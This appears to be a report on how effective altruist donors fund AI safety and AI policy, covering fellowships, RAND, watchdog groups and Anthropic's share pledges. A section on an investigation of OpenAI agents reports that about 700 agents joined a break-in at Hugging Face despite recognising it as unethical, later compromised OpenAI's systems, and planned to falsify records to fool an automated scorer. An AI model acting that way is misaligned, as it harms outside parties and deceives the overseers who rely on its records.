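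Placing staff in government is the most visible kind of influence, because the staff have names, employers and salaries. But a list of names doesn't show what difference the staff made. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare the bills and letters from their offices with those from similar offices without such staff, ideally before and after the staff arrived.

### The Horizon fellowship

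In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a new fellowship in technology policy, or about $190,000 for each of its fifteen fellows, including training and other costs. The fellows worked on AI or biosecurity. Five worked in government, in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar groups, such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

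The fellowship then became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It gives people with technical skills about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host in Washington and pays them to work there for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000.

Politico investigated the programme that October and found, in Lazzaro's summary, that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three chief allies in the inquiry, Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject, as did Richard Blumenthal. Other fellows worked for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees helping to develop AI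 rules. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

Tim Stretton, of the Project on Government Oversight, still thought it improper. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes him as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and that this was a conflict of interest. "Industry" was a loose description of Open Philanthropy, which was a foundation, although it had given OpenAI $30 million. But the objection applies to any donor with strong opinions about a law, since such a donor has an interest in who helps to draft it. One could say the same of the scientific societies that have sponsored fellows in Congress since the 1970s, though few of those societies owed their start to a single donor.

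Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service. He said that Horizon's founders had run the first round as consultants until they could set up their own organisation. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, called the relationship "really hands-off" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and hosts decide together what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

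These replies are slightly at odds with Open Philanthropy's announcement of the first group, which referred to "our Technology Policy Fellowship" and "our fellows". Levine's statement could still be literally true, since a foundation can own a programme and leave the selection to consultants. But Zwetsloot had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. The foundation had less need to screen the fellows itself because it already knew and trusted the person who would.

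Lazzaro also wrote that Open Philanthropy was using its influence "covertly". That word is too strong for the first group, because the foundation had listed every fellow's name and host on its website. But voters who wrote to Senator Heinrich about AI would probably not have known to look there.

Horizon has grown since then. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, and the Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists want tighter controls on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had worked on the bill, but a senator who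 already wanted such controls might well have picked a fellow who agreed with him. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagree with one another about export controls and about effective altruism, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The fellows may have more effect after the fellowship ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an appraisal written for donors, found that everyone who had completed the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon was still recruiting in August 2026 for jobs that begin in 2027, according to a notice at Rutgers University.

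Horizon's money has become harder to trace, however. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists grants of $7.5 million and $3.4 million in 2024 that came through donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a charitable account makes gifts on a donor's advice and doesn't have to name the donor, so outsiders can't tell how much Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna.

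### RAND and the executive order

RAND is a large research institute that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Its head, Jason Matheny, founded CSET and then worked in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, and let Matheny decide how to spend both grants. He put the money into a training programme in technology policy, a research fund, a centre for the study of China and RAND's graduate school, as Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* record.

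The gifts came with almost no conditions. But Open Philanthropy explained the first one by saying it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work", which included running a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded almost alone. A donor doesn't need to set conditions if it can choose a leader whose judgment it trusts.

In the month of the second gift, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which relied on Politico's reporting, linked RAND's part in the order to Open Philanthropy's money. It also drew attention to the order's reporting requirements for AI. RAND's spokesperson replied that RAND exists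 to do research and share the results.

An AI researcher interviewed by Politico thought RAND had gone further than that. In remarks reprinted by the conservative site Liberty Nation, the researcher distinguished "technical assistance", which helps officials carry out their own priorities, from an "influence operation", in which a think tank is the first to recommend the key provisions. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because officials often go to think tanks for recommendations. The researcher did not allege that RAND had altered its findings to suit a donor, which would be much worse.

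In December 2023 the leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a government institute for AI safety. They had learned that NIST planned to fund outside research, reportedly at RAND, and asked how it would choose recipients, since it had announced no open competition. They also complained that people in the field tend to cite one another and hear too little from outside experts. A competition would have been a simple safeguard, because reviewers would have had to compare RAND's proposal with others.

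Senator Ted Cruz complained more broadly in 2024 letters to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examined the case of Ben Buchanan. Matheny brought him from CSET to the White House, and he became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports to China. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown went on paying Buchanan's salary, but the documents show that the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

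Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. If so, no donor gave him his opinions, but Open Philanthropy had funded the institution where he became a leading expert on AI and security, which made a president looking for such an expert more likely to find one with his views.

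### Investigating OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked for help from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. This put Redwood in an awkward position, because a donor who worries about AI might have liked an alarming report, while OpenAI had reason to want a reassuring one.

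*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. It could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the terms. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

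Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood is the clearest financial tie to effective altruism. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, but Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy, where she helped choose its AI safety grants. Alexander Berger defended the arrangement by arguing that philanthropists can act faster than governments. He said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", TNW reported.

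The published report includes findings that either side might have preferred to leave out. It estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack and says they did so despite recognising it as unethical, which OpenAI can't have welcomed. It also includes a finding that anyone who wanted to frighten the public would have been tempted to omit. When agents planned to falsify their own records, they were trying to fool an automated scoring system, and the investigators saw no case in which the target was a human.

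The limits on the investigation came from the agreement with OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report, which they had not seen before it came out. Coefficient's money had helped determine who was available to investigate, but OpenAI had far more say over what they could investigate and publish.

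The same was true two months earlier, when METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) warned at the top of its results that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. If a foundation had demanded the right to approve a grantee's findings about AI risk, critics would rightly have treated that as proof of steering.

### What the watchdogs disclose

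METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She said it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a leading AI company. It has never taken money from the companies themselves, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but does not say how much each gave.

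Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the month and size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient's gifts since June 2022 add up to $47.8 million, about 96% of the itemised total. The latest, $22.7 million in October 2026, is a third of the $68 million Coefficient has committed to Epoch over several years. These public figures show that Epoch depends almost entirely on one donor.

The page also names companies that Epoch has worked for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, without giving the amounts they paid. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, and before it takes on a partner it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. It was less open in 2024 about FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI had paid for. Its contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time the company announced a model that did well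 on the test. Epoch later admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell people, including the mathematicians who wrote the questions.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article, is most critical of SaferAI, which scores twelve companies on 65 safety criteria. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings, and Anthropic consistently comes first. SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The article accepts that the ratings look rigorous but objects to the arrangement, arguing that an early investor in a drug company would have to disclose the conflict if they funded an institute that evaluates the company's drugs.

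The falling scores are good evidence that SaferAI doesn't do Anthropic favours on particular questions. They don't rule out a subtler bias, in which an adviser from Anthropic helps choose criteria that suit Anthropic's way of working. A rival group could test for that by scoring the same companies on its own criteria.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* is careless in places. It gives $336 million first as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011, when the real total is about $7 billion. It also asserts that the safeguards used in medical research "do not exist" in AI safety, although METR has a written policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any that remain. The rules differ a great deal from one group to the next:

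| Group | Main known source of money | Safeguard | What outsiders can't see or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures; donor-advised funds | Refuses donors who want to influence specific policies | Who gave through the funds |
| Redwood | Coefficient Giving | Took no payment from OpenAI for the 2026 investigation | What OpenAI removed from the report |
| METR | Many foundations and individuals | Written conflict policy; no money from AI companies or leading companies' staff | The size of each donation |
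| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Donor list with dates and amounts | The size of company contracts |
| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn | Published scoring method | How it handles conflicts, since it publishes no policy |

### Critics, rejected applicants and the pause

Some grantees feel free to criticise. Transformer, which depends mainly on Coefficient for funding, published both the article on AI safety's insularity and the list of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. But criticising Anthropic or the field is fairly safe for a group whose donor doesn't mind. Criticising Coefficient's own decisions would be a harder test of that freedom, and some of the bluntest criticism of those decisions comes from people it has turned down.

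One of them is the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project, who wrote about its failure in May 2026. Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes his description of the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." He thought this led people to produce too little of the work the field most needed. If grantees censor themselves, we would expect complaints like this mostly from people with nothing left to lose. But people who are only disappointed would also complain, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

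Redwood's accounts show why a grantee might be cautious. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, since American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year a donor promises it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* leaves open whether a donor chose to stop giving, a grant ran out or priorities changed. Coefficient's large grant followed in November 2025. Still, a manager who has seen revenue fall that far will think carefully before annoying the one donor who can replace it.

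Campaigners for a pause in AI development have made the most serious complaint. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who went on to found PauseAI US, wrote that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence with AI companies. If she was right, donors were declining to support a position for tactical reasons, and other groups that hoped for grants had a reason to call for weaker policies than they wanted.

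Confirming this would require knowing which pause groups applied, how good their plans were and why the funders said no. A funder could also refuse because it thinks a pause would fail or do harm, which is an ordinary reason to turn down a grant. Coefficient, which also funds technological progress, may simply disagree with the campaigners. But when one donor supplies most of a field's philanthropic money, its refusal can keep an idea marginal for years.

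The campaigners did have other possible funders. Tallinn's fund favours speed limits on AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, had received an enormous gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin. Elmore's complaint that donors refuse to fund the campaign that would hold AI back most is also hard to reconcile with David Sacks's accusation that the same donors fund panic in order to hold it back.

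Others in the movement predicted that policy groups would avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing Open Philanthropy's support. Horizon's nine Republican placements count against this, at least for Horizon. But its fellowship takes no positions, and a group that wanted to argue for conservative policies might have had more trouble.

### Missing safeguards

Several safeguards that would be easy to adopt are still uncommon. Coefficient could publish its standard grant agreement, so that anyone could see whether it claims a right to review grantees' work. It could publish its reasons for rejecting large proposals, with the applicants' permission, or ask outside reviewers to judge some of those proposals. Multi-year grants, like Epoch's, let a group go longer without worrying about renewal. Promising a final year's funding whenever renewal is refused would also help. Horizon could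 ask people who give through donor-advised funds for permission to name them.

A second large donor with different opinions would probably do more than any of these, because grantees could then risk offending the first. Coefficient has asked for one. It has also begun to recruit founders for projects it wants to exist, which fills gaps but gives it even more say over who works in the field.

None of this would help groups get access to AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR has many donors but still depends on the companies to grant it access, since no law requires them to. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access in the summer of 2026 on terms it had agreed to, and it could refuse next time.

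## Whether AI safety's donors gain when AI companies succeed

Several funders of AI safety research have owned shares in AI companies, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make such shareholders the field's largest donors. Some would become richer if the company did well. In other cases the gain would go to a charity, which would have more to spend on safety if AI companies rose in value. A donor can give up a private profit and still leave a charity dependent on the industry, though critics often treat the two kinds of gain as the same.

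### A board seat and three early investors

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 brought the foundation a board seat but no shares. The foundation's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes the grant, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years, as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky would help oversee OpenAI's work on safety. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. The foundation therefore had a conflict of interest from the start, though it came from friendship and family rather than shares.

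It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, one person recalled that Altman had been relaxed about the arrangement and had more or less invited the foundation to join. Another said it is difficult to show what any single director changed. Karnofsky left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she was one of the four directors who briefly dismissed Altman, which people hoping to profit from OpenAI's success would hardly have done.

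Some AI safety donors have owned shares in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but that they have not disclosed which one.

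Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. After FTX failed, its bankruptcy lawyers sold the shares for roughly $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The stake would be worth many times that now, but it no longer gives anyone in AI safety a reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

Karnofsky has a large indirect interest, because his wife's shares were worth about $20 billion when Anthropic went public. But he no longer helps to run Coefficient Giving. According to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*, he stepped down as co-chief executive in 2023, well before he joined Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his new job had influenced the foundation's grants, but objected that nothing would prevent it from doing so.

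Other staff have made the same move. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was leaving the foundation to help design Claude's character. He had led its work on when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He announced the move openly, but a grantmaker who might later want a job at an AI company has a personal interest in staying on good terms with it, even without owning shares in it.

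### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, but by 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

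Anthropic and its shareholders have promised enormous sums to charity, but some of these promises are much firmer than others. The table shows what each promise is worth at $83 a share.

| Promise | Value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has put in the shares, but it owns the fund and has announced no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
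| Anthropic's match for those shares | $46 billion | Filed plan documents set the terms: three shares for each one from longer-serving staff, one for one from newer staff |
| Pledges by the seven co-founders | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would come to about $112 billion in total at $83 a share. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from the company's filing, that each founder owns about 240 million shares. But the same filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. Most of their shares also can't be sold for a period that could last a year.

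An employee who puts shares into a donor-advised fund can't take them back, so the gift is much more binding than a founder's pledge. But the fund doesn't have to pay out anything in a given year, so the money may take a long time to reach a working charity. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's early gifts don't look much like typical effective altruist giving. This autumn it promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury secretary says one of Anthropic's co-founders also plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

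### If share prices halved

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made the best-known estimate of how much AI companies' success could add to charity. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, started with the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026. To this she added what Anthropic's founders and employees might give. Her total was roughly $370 billion, so Anthropic's people accounted for about $150 billion of it. If these donors gave away a tenth of their assets each year, charities would receive:

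$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

The donors hold nearly all of this wealth as shares in two companies, so the annual sum rises and falls with the share prices:

| Change in share prices | Assets | Yearly giving at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $370 billion | $37 billion |
| Anthropic's halves | $295 billion | $29.5 billion |
| OpenAI's halves | $260 billion | $26 billion |
| Both halve | $185 billion | $18.5 billion |

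If both prices halved, donors could keep giving $37 billion only by paying out 20% of what was left each year, which would use up the money much faster. Ransohoff calculated that giving could approach $100 billion a year if the companies instead doubled in value and donors paid out a larger share.

A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought a 10% payout was reasonable but warned that the sum depends on "two specific and potentially volatile companies". Anthropic's shares were volatile in their first days of trading, losing 21% between the opening trade and the third day's close. Ortutay reports that the company is unprofitable by standard accounting rules and has signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years. It may well earn enough to pay for them, but it would not be extraordinary for such a company's shares to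 fall by half.

Ransohoff's estimate of $150 billion is already out of date, mostly because it predates Anthropic's October announcement of its Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, the promises from Anthropic and its people add up to about $248 billion.

The estimate also covers every cause, including disease, poverty and animal welfare. If 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than all its known philanthropic funders together expected to give in 2026. AI shares would then supply about half of the field's philanthropic money, assuming other donors kept giving the same amount. If both share prices halved, the field would lose about a quarter of its philanthropic income.

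AI safety has already experienced a smaller version of this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that FTX's collapse eliminated about $32 million a year in safety grants. Fraud at a single company caused that loss, whereas AI shares could fall together for ordinary reasons.

TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI systems "at the same moment the case for auditing it strengthens". This would be true if a serious accident caused the fall. But share prices might also fall because AI had stopped improving, and then there would be less need for new safety research. Some philanthropists see AI shares as a hedge, because a charity that owns them has the most to spend when AI is advancing fastest. The hedge would fail, though, if a disaster ruined the companies.

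### Critics who think the movement is too close

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the online magazine AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's argument that effective altruists are too close to AI companies. His subjects include conflicts of interest and a ban on superintelligence, which are connected because a ban would destroy much of Anthropic's value, and with it much of what its shareholders have promised to charity. A law requiring safety plans that Anthropic already publishes would cost them almost nothing. So donors with Anthropic shares have a financial reason to prefer technical research and moderate rules to a campaign for a ban.

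Whether donors act on this financial interest is a separate question. Holly Elmore complained about funders who avoid campaigns for an AI pause in 2023, before most of Anthropic's wealth existed. She alleged that they wanted to keep influence with AI companies, a motive they could have even if none of them owned shares.

Williams's other complaint, about handing the future to AI, concerns effective altruists' beliefs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a related argument in the same magazine two months earlier. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks 2026), he warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. If he is right, selling every share would not help, because these people would want the same future even if they had no financial stake in it.

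AI Frontiers has an interest in this debate. It has ties to the Center for AI Safety, which received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. This doesn't refute either writer. If anything, it shows that a group can take a great deal of effective altruist money and later have ties to a magazine that attacks the movement. But if "humanists" led the opposition to AI companies, as Williams wants, organisations like the center could gain members and donors.

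*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports a less personal version of the criticism, from a March 2026 essay. In this version, effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, where they get rich and then donate to the groups that evaluate those companies. Groups whose work suits the companies attract more of this money than groups that want to restrain them. Nobody has to plan or order this, because donors who like their employer will tend to support work that fits its view of the world.

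The argument is incomplete because employees of the same company can disagree about what it should do, and some might donate to its critics. Researchers could test it over the next few years by comparing the budgets of groups that call for binding limits on AI with those of groups that help companies write their own rules. If the groups calling for limits fell behind as Anthropic's money arrived, even when their plans were equally good, that would be strong evidence for the essay's argument.

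Jacob Davis, who wrote the Jacobin article on effective altruism's spending, focuses less on share prices and argues that the movement mainly cultivates "a self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry". He says the money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships, which provide a comfortable life for a small and already privileged group. If so, members of that group could gain from AI safety funding even if AI companies failed. One of his examples is Manifund, which recently hired Caroline Ellison, a former colleague of Bankman-Fried's who was convicted of fraud.

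Many of the grants go to people who know each other, as Davis says, but research money always goes to researchers, and in a small field most of them do. To show that funders put the subculture first, he would need examples of them rejecting better proposals from outsiders. Manifund is one of the smallest funders in the field, so its choice of staff is weak evidence about the others.

He also argues that AI safety fails effective altruists' own test, because experts increasingly agree that nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe. This is a serious objection to some of the research, but it isn't decisive. People often fund research precisely because nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, and donors who gave up on a technical solution could still pay for work on laws and treaties. Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026 is also hard to describe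 as a safety net for effective altruists.

### Private profit and a charity's budget

Defenders reply that shares already given to charity bring the donor no private gain. If Moskovitz and Tuna have transferred their whole Anthropic stake, a rise in its price can't make them richer. This defence doesn't yet apply to the founders, who still own the shares they have pledged and could change their minds. Even if every founder keeps the promise, each will have about 48 million shares left, worth some $4 billion at $83 a share. Every $10 rise in the share price would add about $480 million to each founder's holding.

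The next table separates the two kinds of gain.

| Donor | Private profit if AI shares rise | More money for charity if AI shares rise |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | None from the Anthropic stake they gave away | Yes, if the nonprofit still holds it |
| Tallinn | Yes, on any Anthropic shares he has kept | Yes, if he gives the gains away |
| Anthropic's founders | Yes, on everything until they give it, then on the fifth they keep | Yes, if they honour their pledges |
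| Anthropic's employees | Yes, on shares they have not donated | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | None, because a nonprofit has no owners | Yes, through its 26% stake |

A charity's financial stake in a company is less troubling than an individual's, because nobody can spend the gain on personal luxuries, but it can still influence decisions. People who run a foundation usually want to do more of what they think is good, and a larger endowment lets them hire more staff and make more grants. They might hesitate to support work that could bring down a company whose shares fund the foundation.

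However, a report from a small safety group is unlikely to move the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A grantee has more reason to worry about offending a donor who is proud of working at Anthropic, and that worry would remain even if the donor sold their shares.

Alexander Berger answered the charge of dependence more directly. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith. That has been true so far, since most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook, but it may become less true. Smith describes Coefficient as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and as one of the two main organisations likely to distribute the new wealth. Berger does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", Pollard reports. But Coefficient has already increased its health grants, partly because it expects more money later, so the boom in AI shares is affecting its plans before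 many of the new donors have given anything.

Foundations could depend much less on AI companies' success by selling AI shares as soon as they receive them and spreading the money across other investments. If the price of AI shares halved, a foundation with a tenth of its assets in them would lose 5% of its endowment, while one that held only AI shares would lose half. The diversified foundation would also gain less if the shares kept rising. An ordinary index fund would still leave it partly dependent on AI, since companies that build AI or make its chips are now among the largest in the market.

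Donors could also use a blind trust, in which an independent manager decides what to sell and doesn't tell them. This works badly at first, because a donor who has just handed over a billion dollars in Anthropic shares knows what the trust contains. It becomes more useful once the manager has had time to sell.

Moskovitz and Tuna could take the simpler step of disclosing which nonprofit received their Anthropic stake and whether it has sold the shares. Outsiders currently can't tell whether that nonprofit also funds groups that evaluate Anthropic.

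## Whether people would worry about AI without the money

David Sacks says that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI, which implies that people would distrust it less if effective altruists had spent their money on something else. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, but we can check what people feared before the money arrived and whether opinion changed when the spending did.

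### Warnings before effective altruism

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science about machines that people cannot easily interrupt. He wrote that anyone who uses one had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem.

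I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in a 1965 essay that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the essay by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, but by 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" rather than "survival".

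The fear also appeared in popular entertainment. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", the robots kill nearly everyone. *The Terminator* came out sixteen years before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

So effective altruists did not invent the idea. But for decades after Good's essay, hardly anyone worked on preventing the disaster he had described, and a critic could say that the fear was limited to academics and films until donors paid to spread it. The obvious reply is that the computers of those decades could barely hold a conversation, so few people had a practical reason to worry. AI systems then improved over the same years that safety groups' budgets grew, so their effects on opinion are hard to separate.

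### Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were famous for their work on neural networks long before they warned about extinction. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said recent chatbots had convinced him that AI might overtake people much sooner than he had thought. The same year, Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

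Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, gave Bengio's Montreal institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, but he was already one of the most successful scientists in his field and hardly needed the money. He and Hinton may also have picked up arguments that Yudkowsky or Bostrom made first. LeCun heard the same arguments and thinks the probability of such a catastrophe is effectively zero, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes. Funding does not easily explain why the three prizewinners disagree, though this doesn't settle who is right.

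In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the year's best-known warning about AI, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it. Some ran AI companies or had long-standing ties to effective altruism, but many had neither, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu.

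Open Philanthropy's grants to the centre helped pay the people who wrote the sentence, including the word "extinction", and collected the signatures. The signatories would presumably have held much the same opinions without the centre, but journalists and legislators would have had no single document to cite. The list is poor evidence of how common the opinion was, because it doesn't record who declined to sign.

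### What AI researchers think

Surveys are better for that, though the largest series comes from AI Impacts, which Open Philanthropy has funded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied in autumn 2023. The researchers asked random subgroups for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI. The means were higher, at 14% to 19%, because some respondents gave very large figures.

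AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Their median should have been lower if the survey's numbers came mainly from people close to effective altruism. Only about a tenth of respondents called the subject a particular interest. The invitation did not mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept it unless they recognised the organisers.

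AI Impacts also denies shaping the survey to please donors, partly on the grounds that money for such work has been easy to find. A critic might answer that the money is easy to find because donors like the subject. Donors' interest would explain why the survey exists, but not why researchers who had barely thought about extinction answered as they did.

The wording is a more serious problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and one of the researchers AI Impacts invited, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. A related study cited by Grace and colleagues supports his point. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell almost a millionfold when they were first given the odds of some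 other rare events. The 5% is reasonable evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it does not reliably show how large they think it is.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. The question was open, so it did not prompt them to mention existential risk. Only 3% named it, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). AI Impacts objects that the survey had a response rate of just 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers.

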